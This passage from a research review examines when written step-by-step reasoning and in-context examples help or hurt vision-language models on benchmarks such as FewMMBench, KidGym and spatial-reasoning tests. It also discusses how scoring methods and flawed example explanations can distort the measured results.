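| Commonsense | 75.2% | 80.8% | 80.4% | 31.6% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Temporal | 63.2% | 68.4% | 62.0% | 47.6% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Coreference | 92.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 9.2% | 91.2% | 88.0% |
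| Average | 81.3% | 84.5% | 82.1% | 36.2% | 78.5% | 77.6% |

With eight similar examples, reasoning lowered the average score of 25 of the 26 models, and the median change across all 26 was about −4 points. The exception, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, gained 0.9 points, which could be chance. Dogan and colleagues write that reasoning made every model worse on every type of task, which is almost true of the averages.

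These averages weight the nine tasks equally. The averages printed in the paper's detailed results are usually a point or two lower for prompts with reasoning, and don't match the task scores beside them. The paper's overview table also mislabels the scores for eight examples without reasoning as scores for four examples with reasoning.

The claim about tasks is too broad. With four examples, written reasoning improved commonsense scores in nine models, eight of which have at least 7 billion parameters. InternVL3-8B, for example, went from 79.2% to 84.4%. Each gain is small enough to be chance on 250 questions, but the gains don't fit a rule that written reasoning always hurts. Temporal reasoning scores fell in almost every model, including from 63.6% to 53.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. So knowing that a task involves reasoning is not enough to predict whether writing out the steps will help.

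With eight examples, models under 7 billion parameters lost an average of 8 points, while the rest lost an average of 2. Two 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5 fell by 19 and 24 points.

All of these losses are relative to plain examples, whereas KidGym's gains are relative to direct answers with no examples. This difference matters less than it might seem, because even compared with direct answers, only seven of the 26 models did better with eight examples that included written reasoning. Three of those seven were the base models that had needed examples to answer properly.

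### What goes wrong in the reasoning

In an appendix, Dogan and colleagues show several kinds of failure. Some models described things that weren't in the picture, such as movement or the wrong color. Some gave no reasoning even when told explicitly to think step by step. Others produced garbled text or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Sometimes the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong, often apparently because of the examples in the prompt.

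These cases illustrate the problem but don't show which failure was most common. Invented details would be a reason to avoid written reasoning on visual questions, because they mean that writing made the model's account of the picture worse. An endless loop only keeps the model from reaching an answer, and better training or a different prompt might fix it.

Flaws in the examples may also account for some of the losses. Three annotators checked 450 examples and, by majority vote, judged the final answer correct in 82.2%. The reasoning scored 4.01 out of 5 on average, and about a third of the examples scored below 4. Dogan and colleagues consider this quality high enough to attribute the losses to the models.

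But a prompt contains several examples. If errors are independent, the chance that all k answers in a prompt are correct is:

P(all correct) = 0.822ᵏ

That is 46% for four examples and 21% for eight, so most prompts would include at least one answer that the annotators didn't accept. Some of these answers may be mistakes in the original benchmarks, which would also affect the plain examples, but flawed explanations affect only the prompts with reasoning. Rerunning the test with human-corrected explanations would show how much those flaws matter.

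### How scoring can distort the comparison

The researchers used pattern-matching software to extract each model's choice from its reply. They acknowledge that it can misread unexpected replies. The reported score depends on two quantities:

score = share of replies with a readable answer × accuracy of those answers

A prompt can change either one. Plain examples help with the first by showing a short answer in the right format. Long reasoning can interfere with it, as in KidGym, because a model may stop before choosing an option or state its choice in an unusual way.

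Some scores are so low that poor visual understanding probably isn't the cause. With four similar examples, the base version of xGen-MM scored 56.8% on coreference, and adding reasoning reduced that to 11.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. InternVL2.5-4B fell from 82.4% to 48.4% on plurality, about chance level. The paper doesn't report the share of unreadable replies, so readers can't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones.

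Dogan and colleagues also used a second method that needs no written reply. It computes the perplexity of each answer option:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the option and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i, given everything before it. The option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. By this measure, Idefics2-8B scored above 95% on temporal reasoning with eight similar examples. It scored 45.6% with four examples when it had to write an answer.

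That gap shows how much the scoring method can matter, though perplexity has its own biases because it also depends on how familiar an option's wording is. The researchers used perplexity only for prompts without reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning made the models' judgments worse or just made their answers harder to extract.

Multiple-choice scores also understate real gains. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. With two captions to choose from, a 10-point increase in k raises the score by only 5 points.

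### An earlier study found benefits from reasoning

Two years earlier, largely the same team had reported that both examples and written reasoning help. In *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on VALSE, a benchmark that later supplied many of FewMMBench's questions. Each model saw a picture and one sentence and had to say whether the sentence was true. Ten of the models could accept examples in their prompts.

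The table shows average accuracy with zero and four examples. OpenFlamingo is an open model based on Flamingo. Its three other versions gave similar results with reasoning.

| Model | No examples | Random | Similar | Similar with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-9B | 45.2% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 77.2% |
| Idefics-9B, instruction-tuned | 54.6% | 63.4% | 68.3% | 77.2% |
| Idefics2-8B | 72.7% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
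| xGen-MM | 37.5% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.1% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| MMICL | 59.2% | 59.3% | 61.7% | 28.4% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 17.2% | 51.7% | 56.3% | 33.8% |

Reasoning brought Idefics-9B large gains, including a rise on coreference from 53.6%, close to guessing, to 82.8%. But only four of the ten models improved with reasoning, so the paper's general conclusion that it boosts performance is too strong. MMICL and the OpenFlamingo models wrote out their reasoning but then often failed to answer yes or no. The paper also describes reasoning as helping OpenFlamingo-3B on spatial relations, but the results table shows a fall from 52.9% to 29.9%.

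Idefics2-8B took part in both studies, which allows a more direct comparison. Three FewMMBench tasks draw all their questions from VALSE. These are the model's scores on them with four similar examples:

| Task | 2024: plain | 2024: with reasoning | FewMMBench: plain | FewMMBench: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 69.7% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Actions | 72.6% | 77.0% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
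| Coreference | 59.8% | 70.7% | 86.0% | 80.8% |

The question format probably explains much of the difference. Two captions side by side show the model which detail to check. With only one sentence, the model has to find the possible error itself, and writing a description of the picture may help with that. The plain scores were also lower in the 2024 study, which left more room for improvement.

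The explanations also differed. In the VALSE study, Dogan and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT to write them and removed the bad ones by hand, while FewMMBench used an automatic filter. Better explanations could have produced better results, but no experiment has varied only the quality of the explanations.

Similar examples also helped in 2024, raising Idefics-9B's score from 59.2% to 81.0% on questions about whether something is present. This may be because sentences with similar wording often have the same yes-or-no answer, so a model could do better by copying the answers in the examples. Copying would help less when the model has to choose between two captions. Neither study tested this explanation.

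### Text-only examples work better on olympiad problems

FewMMBench's questions need little calculation or specialist knowledge. OMIBench is much harder, with over 1,000 olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics and about three images per problem. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) found in *OMIBench* that examples brought consistent but limited gains. Text-only examples worked best, followed by examples with several images and then examples with one image.

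Chen and colleagues infer that models use text from examples more effectively than images. This is plausible because a worked solution can show a method that applies to a new problem, while a diagram from a different problem is usually irrelevant. Extra images may also confuse models, and each example with images adds more of them. Accuracy rose when the researchers joined all of a problem's images into one without changing their content, which suggests that models have trouble keeping track of separate images.

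Every example in FewMMBench includes an image, so the results don't show whether text-only examples would have caused fewer losses. They also can't show that the OMIBench ranking applies to simple visual questions, where there is little method for an example to demonstrate.

Chen and colleagues also compared common chain-of-thought prompts and found no statistically significant differences, but accuracy rose almost steadily as they raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On these problems, the amount of written reasoning seems to matter more than the prompt's wording.

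### Why FewMMBench and KidGym disagree

The two benchmarks cover different parts of the comparison. None of the studies in this table has usable results for all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | KidGym | 2024 VALSE study | FewMMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | Yes | Tried and dropped | No |
| Examples, answer only | One example, with reasons | Yes | Yes |
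| Examples with reasoning, then reasoning from the model | No | Yes | Yes |

KidGym told the model to reason and let it do so in its own way. FewMMBench's prompt also included four or eight explanations written for other questions, and the model could copy their style, mistakes or conclusions. A lower score with this prompt doesn't mean that a simple instruction to reason would also have lowered the score. The team had tried such an instruction in 2024 but dropped it because models often went straight to an answer.

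The tasks differ too. Most FewMMBench questions are about something a model can see in one look, so a written description adds a chance of error without breaking the problem into easier parts. A KidGym episode takes several actions, so reasoning can help a model plan even when it doesn't improve its vision, and small gains on each action add up.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Size alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B gained from the instruction in KidGym but lost 2.4 and 0.5 points in FewMMBench when given eight examples that included written reasoning. Size may still matter, because FewMMBench tested no models above 9 billion parameters and its losses shrink as models get bigger, so larger models might lose nothing.

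The most useful missing test, which would take little work, is to give FewMMBench's questions to the same 26 models with an instruction to reason but no examples. If accuracy rose, the examples would be the likely cause of the losses, but if it fell, the cause would more likely be the questions themselves or the way the software processes long answers.

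## Direct answers against step-by-step reasoning in perception and reasoning tasks

The simplest test of chain-of-thought prompting is to ask a model each question twice, once telling it to answer directly and once telling it to reason first. FewMMBench did not include this comparison, but Jin and colleagues ran it on 12 kinds of task with 14 models that had no special training to reason at length. On average, written reasoning raised accuracy in mathematics, science and questions about several images, but lowered it in counting objects, locating them and answering questions that need everyday knowledge.

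Later experiments explain part of the loss. When a model describes a picture before answering, its answer mostly follows the description, but many open models describe pictures less accurately than they answer direct questions about them. The newest frontier models mostly avoid this problem.

### Twelve tasks with two prompts

The 14 models include several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3, as well as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jin and colleagues classify the first six tasks in this table as perception and the other six as reasoning.

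| Task | Source of the questions | Questions | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | MME, MMStar, MMT-Bench | 600 | Plotted only |
| Reading text in images | TextVQA, OCRBench | 400 | Plotted only |
| Visual grounding (drawing a box around a described object) | RefCOCO, RefCOCOg | 300 | −4.6 |
| Avoiding hallucination | HallusionBench, POPE | 500 | Plotted only |
| Everyday knowledge | A-OKVQA | 200 | −3.3 |
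| Counting | Super-CLEVR | 200 | −4.8 |
| Mathematics | MathVerse | 200 | +6.1 |
| Science | MMMU | 200 | +2.9 |
| Logic | PuzzleVQA | 200 | Larger models gain, smaller ones often lose |
| Algorithms | AlgoPuzzleVQA | 200 | Larger models gain, smaller ones often lose |
| Spatial reasoning | SpatialEval | 200 | Plotted only |
| Several images | MUIRBench | 200 | +4.9 |

The paper shows each model's gain in a chart but prints only the averages. Each model answered every question once with each prompt, at a setting that makes replies partly random. If a share d of the n answers change between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the standard error of one model's gain is roughly:

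standard error = √(d / n)

With 200 questions and a fifth of the answers changing, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 3 points, so a gain of 5 points in a single model could easily be chance. The averages across the 14 models are more reliable, but they also depend on which 200 questions the researchers drew, because every model answered the same ones. The science gain and the knowledge loss are the least certain of the six figures.

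Jin and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought suits reasoning tasks and can harm perception tasks, but this division is at best a rough guide. The paper classes A-OKVQA questions as perception even though they require knowledge that isn't in the picture, and it reports no consistent gain for spatial reasoning, which it classes as a reasoning task. Chain-of-thought helped on tasks with several images because models tended to describe each image and then reason from the combined descriptions.

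The direct answers were only requested, not forced, so unasked reasoning may have shrunk both the gains and the losses.

### Earlier studies found losses too

*Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (Awal, Zhang and Agrawal, 2023) reported larger losses in older models. The researchers tested two sizes of BLIP-2 and one of LLaVA on four benchmarks, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 5 to 14 points. On A-OKVQA, the larger BLIP-2 model scored 54.7% with the best direct prompt and 47.4% with the best chain-of-thought prompt. The comparison slightly favors direct answers, because the researchers chose the best of five direct prompts but only the best of two chain-of-thought prompts. Most models' averages varied by only a few points between reasonable direct prompts, so the wider choice of direct prompts can't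 explain the whole loss.

Self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With 30 chains per question, the same BLIP-2 model scored 54.5%. Many of its mistakes must have differed from one chain to the next, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most chains share. But 30 chains only about matched the accuracy of a single direct answer, and they took far more computation.

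Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024) asked in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* whether the difficulty lay in seeing or in reasoning. They used computer-generated scenes, so they could give a language model a complete and correct text description in place of the picture. On PTR, a benchmark about the parts of objects, the language model inside BLIP-2 scored about 18 points higher with the description than the full system did with the picture.

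Chain-of-thought helped only the largest language model in that study, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and only marginally. Because that model received text descriptions instead of images, its gain is not evidence that written reasoning helps a model interpret a picture.

### Newer results on counting and locating objects

Other researchers have found different effects on the two perception tasks with the largest losses. *TriViewBench* (2026), a benchmark about structures seen from several views, reports an average change of +0.9 points on counting, with no consistent direction. Its explanation is that reasoning can't recover details the model failed to perceive. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on the benchmark's simple visual judgments but raised it by 4.2 points on tasks that involve recovering a whole structure. On those tasks, the large open models gained 17 points and the small ones lost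 about 3.

*When Thinking Drifts* (2025) reports that in video tasks, reasoning improved the counting of movements and actions but hurt quick judgments, such as whether the scene had changed. Counting events over time requires keeping a tally, and writing may help with that. Reasoning also slightly helped the larger ordinary models on KidGym's counting game, which involves planning. No single rule about reasoning therefore covers all counting tasks.

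The evidence on grounding is weaker still. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought made proprietary models better at drawing boxes around objects but worse at pointing to them with a single pair of coordinates. The box result contradicts the average loss that Jin and colleagues measured.

Their prompts may be part of the reason. Both grounding prompts include an instruction to give "the option's letter from the given choices", although the task has no choices, and then an instruction to give the coordinates of a box. They don't specify whether to give two corners or one corner with a width and height. In the published example, InternVL3-38B gave two corners after reasoning but used a different format in its direct answer. Unless the scoring software handled both formats, some of the measured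 loss may come from how the models wrote the coordinates.

Step-by-step reasoning can also reduce accuracy on charts, where the main difficulty is often reading the right values. On ChartQA, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 83.4% to 79.2% and InternVL3.5-4B's from 86.3% to 82.3%, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

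### A counting question and a geometry question

Two examples in the appendix to Jin and colleagues' paper show how writing out the reasoning can help or hurt, but not how often it does either.

The counting question is how many different items are in a picture, and the correct answer is nine. When prompted to reason, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter, a gray car with a red stripe, a teal car, a small teal car and a small blue car, then answered 7. It counted its list correctly but had left out two objects. Once it had written the list, the model could count the entries without using the picture again. With a direct prompt there is no list, so the number has to come from the network's internal computation, as in the dot-counting experiment by Che and colleagues.

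The geometry question shows four angles along a straight line, labeled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and asks for x. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168, which is wrong. Told to reason, it used the fact that the angles add up to 180 degrees:

x/6 + x/4 + x/3 + x/2 = 15x/12 = 180, so x = 144

Here the model only has to read four clear labels and then do algebra, which it can work through one step at a time in writing. But a small reading error would still make the answer wrong. If the model had read x/6 as x/5, correct algebra would have given about 140.

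### Why reasoning might fail: probes, reflection and attention

Jin and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning steps are unnecessary or distracting in perception tasks, but they didn't test this directly on counting or grounding. They go on to analyze what limits written reasoning, mostly in mathematics and logic.

In logic puzzles, over 80% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about what was in the picture, rather than from misreading it or making an arithmetic mistake. One example shows a hexagon with the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and a missing number. When answering directly, GPT-4o correctly gave 3, which makes three pairs that each add up to 10. When told to reason, it read the five numbers correctly but paired them wrongly, tried several other patterns and ended with 8.

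The researchers then broke the problems into smaller questions called probes. Answering a visual probe, such as whether two triangles are similar, requires the picture. A textual probe involves only a later step, such as solving an equation. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes, GPT-4.1 filtered them, and a manual check of 400 found 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes accurate. Models scored about 20 points lower on visual probes than on textual ones, and their visual scores correlated more strongly with their scores on the full problems.

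These results fit the idea that vision is the bottleneck, but they are correlations across models, and a generally better model would probably do better on both the probes and the full problems. The visual probes may also just be harder questions. The instructions printed in the appendix for filtering textual probes require that a probe *can't* be answered without the image, when a textual probe should be answerable without it. This may be a copying error, but if GPT-4.1 did use those instructions, some of the "textual" probes needed the image too.

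For the third analysis, the researchers divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts, and GPT-4.1 marked where the model reconsidered the picture and where it reconsidered its own argument. The model reconsidered its argument most often around the middle of the chain, and it reconsidered the picture steadily less as the chain went on. The paper's title, *Look Light, Think Heavy*, refers to this pattern.

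A decline in visual reflection isn't necessarily a fault. In the geometry problem above, it makes sense to read the labels first and then do algebra. The labeling instructions also count "actively describing" something in the picture as visual reflection, so the high rate at the start may partly come from ordinary description.

Attention weights show a similar change. As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and three other reasoning models wrote more, they gave more attention to their own text and less to the image. Some of this would happen even if a model treated all tokens alike. With V image tokens and T text tokens, equal attention to every token would give the image a share of:

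image share = V / (V + T)

For an image of 256 tokens, the image's share would fall from 72% after 100 text tokens to 11% after 2,000. A low share doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image, since a little well-placed attention may be enough. These four reasoning models are not among the 14 ordinary models whose counting and grounding got worse.

Only the analysis by Jin and colleagues changed what the models saw, hiding essential parts of the images behind mosaics. The models expressed more doubt about both the picture and their arguments, but they still tended to answer when they should have declined. Hiding the details clearly caused the extra doubt, but the experiment doesn't show that the losses in the main comparison came from paying too little attention to the image. Showing that requires changing the written reasoning or the image while keeping everything else the same.

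### When the answer follows the text

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) takes this approach. It uses two-option questions about position, depth and distance, such as which of two shapes is in front. For both prompts, Zhang writes the start of the model's final answer, then takes whichever option letter the model gives the higher probability. This prevents unrequested reasoning in the direct runs and ensures that every answer is readable. The chain-of-thought runs allow up to 512 tokens of reasoning.

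The table shows the results of seven ordinary models on 2,850 questions. For the last column, Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length and started a new turn before the answer.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Gain from reasoning | Gain from neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3% | 71.5% | −8.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% | 82.1% | −3.9 | +0.7 |
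| InternVL3-8B | 89.6% | 84.5% | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4% | 67.2% | −9.2 | −2.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5% | 72.8% | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 87.6% | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3% | 85.8% | +2.5 | +0.7 |

Neutral text did little harm, so the losses came from what the models wrote, not from the extra length. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, which is evidence against fading attention to the image as the cause, at least for short reasoning. The evidence is weaker for the much longer chains that reasoning models write.

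Zhang then kept each model's reasoning, removed its concluding sentence and swapped the picture for one with the opposite answer. The effect of the swap is:

image effect = P(original answer | original image) − P(original answer | swapped image)

Here "original answer" means the correct answer for the original image. An effect of 100 points means the answer always follows the image, and 0 means the image makes no difference. With photographs and their mirror images, the average effect was 69.6 points for direct answers but only 3.4 when the model's earlier reasoning stayed in place. The reasoning had described the original photograph wrongly in 125 cases, and the models corrected none of these errors.

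A model should normally follow its own reasoning, so whether doing so harms its answers depends on whether the reasoning is right. Zhang tested this by correcting the model's first statement about which shape was in front and letting it continue. Five of six models then scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12 points lower, mainly because it often drew the wrong conclusion from a true statement.

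Models got 3,014 questions right when they answered directly but wrong when they reasoned first. In 57% of these cases, the reasoning ended with a false statement about the picture. In another 24%, it ended with a true statement, but the model still gave the wrong answer. For instance, a model might write that F is in front of K and then answer "no" when asked whether K is behind F. In the remaining cases, the reasoning stated no relation.

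Zhang splits the overall gain into two parts, for questions where the model writes down a spatial relation:

gain = (accuracy of the written relation − direct accuracy) + effect of the answer step

On drawings where the nearer shape is always larger, Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers were 83.0% accurate, but the relations it wrote during step-by-step reasoning were only 61.5% accurate, a loss of 21.5 points. The step from written relation to final answer recovered 0.7 points. On drawings without this size clue, InternVL3-8B's written relations were 12.4 points more accurate than its direct answers, so it gained overall despite losing 6.3 points at the answer step. When answering directly, it had relied on lower position as a sign that an object was closer, and writing reduced that reliance.

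A model may contain the information needed for a correct answer even when it writes a wrong one. In three models, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors at the point where the model named the relation. The classifier recovered the true order of the shapes with 88% to 93% accuracy, even when the text was wrong. Shifting the vectors in the direction the classifier identified didn't make the models' answers more accurate, so the result shows that the information was present but not that the models could use it.

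The size of the accuracy loss depends a lot on the images. When the drawings in which the nearer shape is always larger are excluded, only three of the eight models in the main comparison (the seven above and a reasoning model) had a statistically significant loss, and one had a gain. On a separate set of 767 questions about natural images, no model's overall change was significant. Accuracy fell by 7 points on one depth test but rose by 9 on a height test, where direct answers were less accurate than guessing.

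Zhang also tested six frontier models on a harder set of overlapping shapes. Reasoning changed their accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.9 points. GPT-6-Astra rose from 91.3% to 93.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 85.2% to 84.7%. The models' written statements were about as accurate as their direct answers, so relying on those statements did no harm.

Zhang replaced the image but kept each model's written reasoning about the original. Claude, GPT and Gemini-4-Argon then gave answers that matched the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, HY4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ran with built-in reasoning off, gave answers that matched the old reasoning. Claude and GPT did some hidden reasoning before their final answers, which may have helped them use the new image. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't show that hidden reasoning was the cause.

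### Results across spatial benchmarks

Tests on established benchmarks also find losses, though with less control over what causes them. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, compared the two kinds of prompt on 13 spatial benchmarks. These are averages over all 13:

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
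|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5% | 56.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 59.7% | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1% | 64.5% | −2.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4% | 61.9% | −4.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4% | 62.3% | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 65.6% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.0% | −0.7 |

The three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL lost similar amounts, so a larger model isn't enough to remove the problem. GPT-5's "direct" answers, like o3's in KidGym, may include hidden reasoning.

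Some of the measured losses may come from unusable replies, as in FewMMBench. More than half of InternVL3.5-38B's loss comes from two benchmarks. On one, MMSIBench, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, far below the roughly 26% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with a blank image. InternVL3.5-38B also lost 40 points on the simple judgments in *TriViewBench*, which attributes such large drops to overthinking.

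InternVL3-8B, which is not in the table, also has suspicious scores. It got only 57.1% on the 3D questions in CV-Bench, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B got when given a blank image. Zhang measured it at 85.5% on that benchmark's depth questions. So its small loss in the study by Kancheti and colleagues is poor evidence that it handles written reasoning well.

A test with blank images gives clearer evidence of harm from chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers replaced every image with a gray rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time without chain-of-thought and 43.4% with it. Only the prompt differed, so the instruction to reason made the model more likely to answer without evidence.

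### Telling the model what to write

The instruction "Reason step by step" doesn't specify what the model should write. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with more specific instructions on VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. With tree-of-thought prompting, the model explores several lines of reasoning; with least-to-most, it solves simpler parts first; and with a cognitive map, it places objects on a 10 × 10 grid. With TRACE, the paper's own method, the model writes down the room's layout, the camera's path and a separate entry for each object with estimated coordinates.

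| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.6 | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| Step by step | 53.7 | 29.8 | 37.5 |
| Tree-of-thought | 58.9 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Least-to-most | 59.5 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Cognitive map | 59.7 | 35.5 | 36.9 |
| TRACE | 60.2 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

These scores combine multiple-choice accuracy with partial credit for numerical answers. For example, answering five chairs when there are four earns half the credit.

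The general instruction added only 1 point for Gemini, whose training already included step-by-step reasoning, but the more specific prompts added 6 to 8 points. Telling a model to reason can therefore be nearly redundant even when telling it *how* to reason still helps. Qwen's large loss with the general prompt comes mostly from one task, estimating the size of objects, where its score fell from 49.3 to 16.3. Written reasoning alone can't be the cause, because Qwen scored above 50 on that task with each of the more specific prompts.

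TRACE's effect on counting depended on the model. Listing every object separately raised Gemini's counting score from 33.8 to 47.6 but lowered Qwen's from 33.4 to 22.1. The quality of the models' descriptions of the videos may explain the difference. When each model had only its own description and not the video, Gemini's overall score was almost the same as when it answered directly from the video, while Qwen's was about 6 points lower.

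## Experiments that change the examples to see what models use

A worked example lowered most models' scores on KidGym, but Ye and colleagues didn't change the example to find out why. Other researchers have removed the pictures from examples, swapped the answers, or taken the examples from a different dataset.

Their results suggest that models need examples when a question has no definite answer without them. When the question is already clear, examples mostly show the expected answer format, and models sometimes seem to copy from them. Large recent models can also use examples to overcome a wrong expectation about a picture.

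### Tasks that need examples and tasks that don't

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, distinguish tasks that the question defines from tasks that only the examples define. A model may not know the answer to "What is this surf trick called?", but it can understand the question without examples. But if it has to name the object in a picture with one of two invented words, "dax" or "perpo", it can't answer until examples show which objects are daxes, however good it is at recognizing objects.

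The same is true of a picture of "2 ? 7" in which the question mark stands for an unknown operation. The answer could be 9, −5 or 14. One example, 1 ? 3 = 4, shows that the operation is addition.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, express the effect of examples as a formula:

p(answer | question, examples) = Σ p(answer | question, s) × p(s | question, examples)

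The sum is over the possible methods s. For "2 ? 7" these are addition, subtraction and multiplication. A model with perfect arithmetic that had to guess among them would be right a third of the time. The example makes addition almost certain. For "How many red cups are there?" the right method is already very likely, so examples help little. In this formula, examples affect only the choice of method, not how well the model counts cups.

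### Examples from a different dataset

If examples teach a model how to answer questions about pictures, they should still help when they come from a different dataset of similar questions. Huang and colleagues tested this with two older models, OpenFlamingo and Idefics2, on TextVQA and on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They took examples either from the test question's own dataset or from the other one.

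OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the same dataset as the test question, but examples from the other dataset brought little or no improvement. Choosing examples similar to the test question worked better than choosing at random when the examples came from the same dataset, but worse when they came from the other one.

Answer format probably explains much of this. The scoring software accepted only exact matches with a list of answers, so a correct two-word reply could be marked wrong if the listed answer was a single word. Examples from the same dataset show the model which format the list uses.

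Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, tested this explanation by changing the scoring. Examples had modestly improved several models' scores on visual questions and image captions. When a language model judged the meaning of each reply instead of its exact wording, the gains almost disappeared, mainly because the scores without examples went up. On VizWiz, for instance, some models had replied "I don't know" where the official answer was "unanswerable". This may also account for part of Flamingo's 18-point gain on VizWiz.

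Newer models show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues compared accuracy without examples to the best accuracy with one, two, four or eight. Examples raised accuracy in 16 of 24 comparisons on TextVQA and OK-VQA, where software scores answers by matching their wording, but in only 15 of 42 on three benchmarks where GPT-4o mini judged the answers. These counts are low even though picking the best of four results favors examples. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA but stayed at 84.0% on A-OKVQA. The benchmarks also differ in content, so scoring may not be the only reason for the difference.

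Examples without reasoning can interfere with a model trained to reason. LLaVA-CoT, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 56.3% on the science and commonsense benchmark M³CoT with no examples and 42.3% with eight examples that contained only answers. Its score rose to 51.0% when the examples also included reasoning it had written. The mismatch in format between the examples and the model's usual output therefore accounts for much of the loss, but not all.

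The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered much less. Huang and colleagues removed examples that the model had answered wrongly, gave it the benchmarks' own explanations to base its reasoning on, or did both. In two reasoning models on three benchmarks, none of these changes moved accuracy by more than 2.4 points. This makes flawed explanations a less likely cause of the larger losses in FewMMBench, although FewMMBench used different models and questions.

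### Removing the pictures and scrambling the text

In early experiments, models made little use of the pictures in their examples. When Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) removed or blanked out those pictures in prompts for models built like Flamingo, performance hardly changed (*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*). Removing the picture that the test question was about cut performance on visual questions by up to half.

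Changes to the text had very different effects:

- With random English words in place of the answers, performance fell almost to zero.
- With a different question attached to each answer, it fell considerably.
- With another answer to the same question, such as "5" instead of "3" for the number of books in a picture, it fell only slightly.

The models therefore seem to have used the examples to learn what kind of answer to give, without checking whether it fitted the picture.

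The design of these models is one reason. In the layers that bring in visual information, each word can draw only on the most recent image before it. The words of the test question can therefore draw directly on the test image, but information from the example images can reach them only through the text of the examples. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen-VL, which doesn't have this restriction, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

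Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024, *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*) found that the importance of the pictures in examples depends on the task. They gave 16 examples to Idefics-9B. On visual questions, removing the pictures or replacing them with random ones lowered the score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, while attaching random questions lowered it by 9.5. But in image classification, where each example was a picture and a label, removing the pictures eliminated almost all of the examples' benefit.

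Training can make a model rely more on its examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) found that shuffling either the answers or the images in the examples lowered the scores of models trained specifically to learn from examples by 33 to 52 points. The same model without this training lost much less. The two shuffles had an equal effect, which indicates that the trained models used the link between each image and its answer.

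### Majority votes and the latest answer

A model can get the right answer from examples without learning the task. If most of the examples that resemble a test picture have the label "cat", then "cat" is a good guess. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues compared Idefics-9B with a simple vote that works this way. The vote chooses the label R with the highest total:

score(R) = Σ exp(Sᵢ), over all examples i with label R

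Here Sᵢ is the similarity between example i and the test item, as measured by CLIP.

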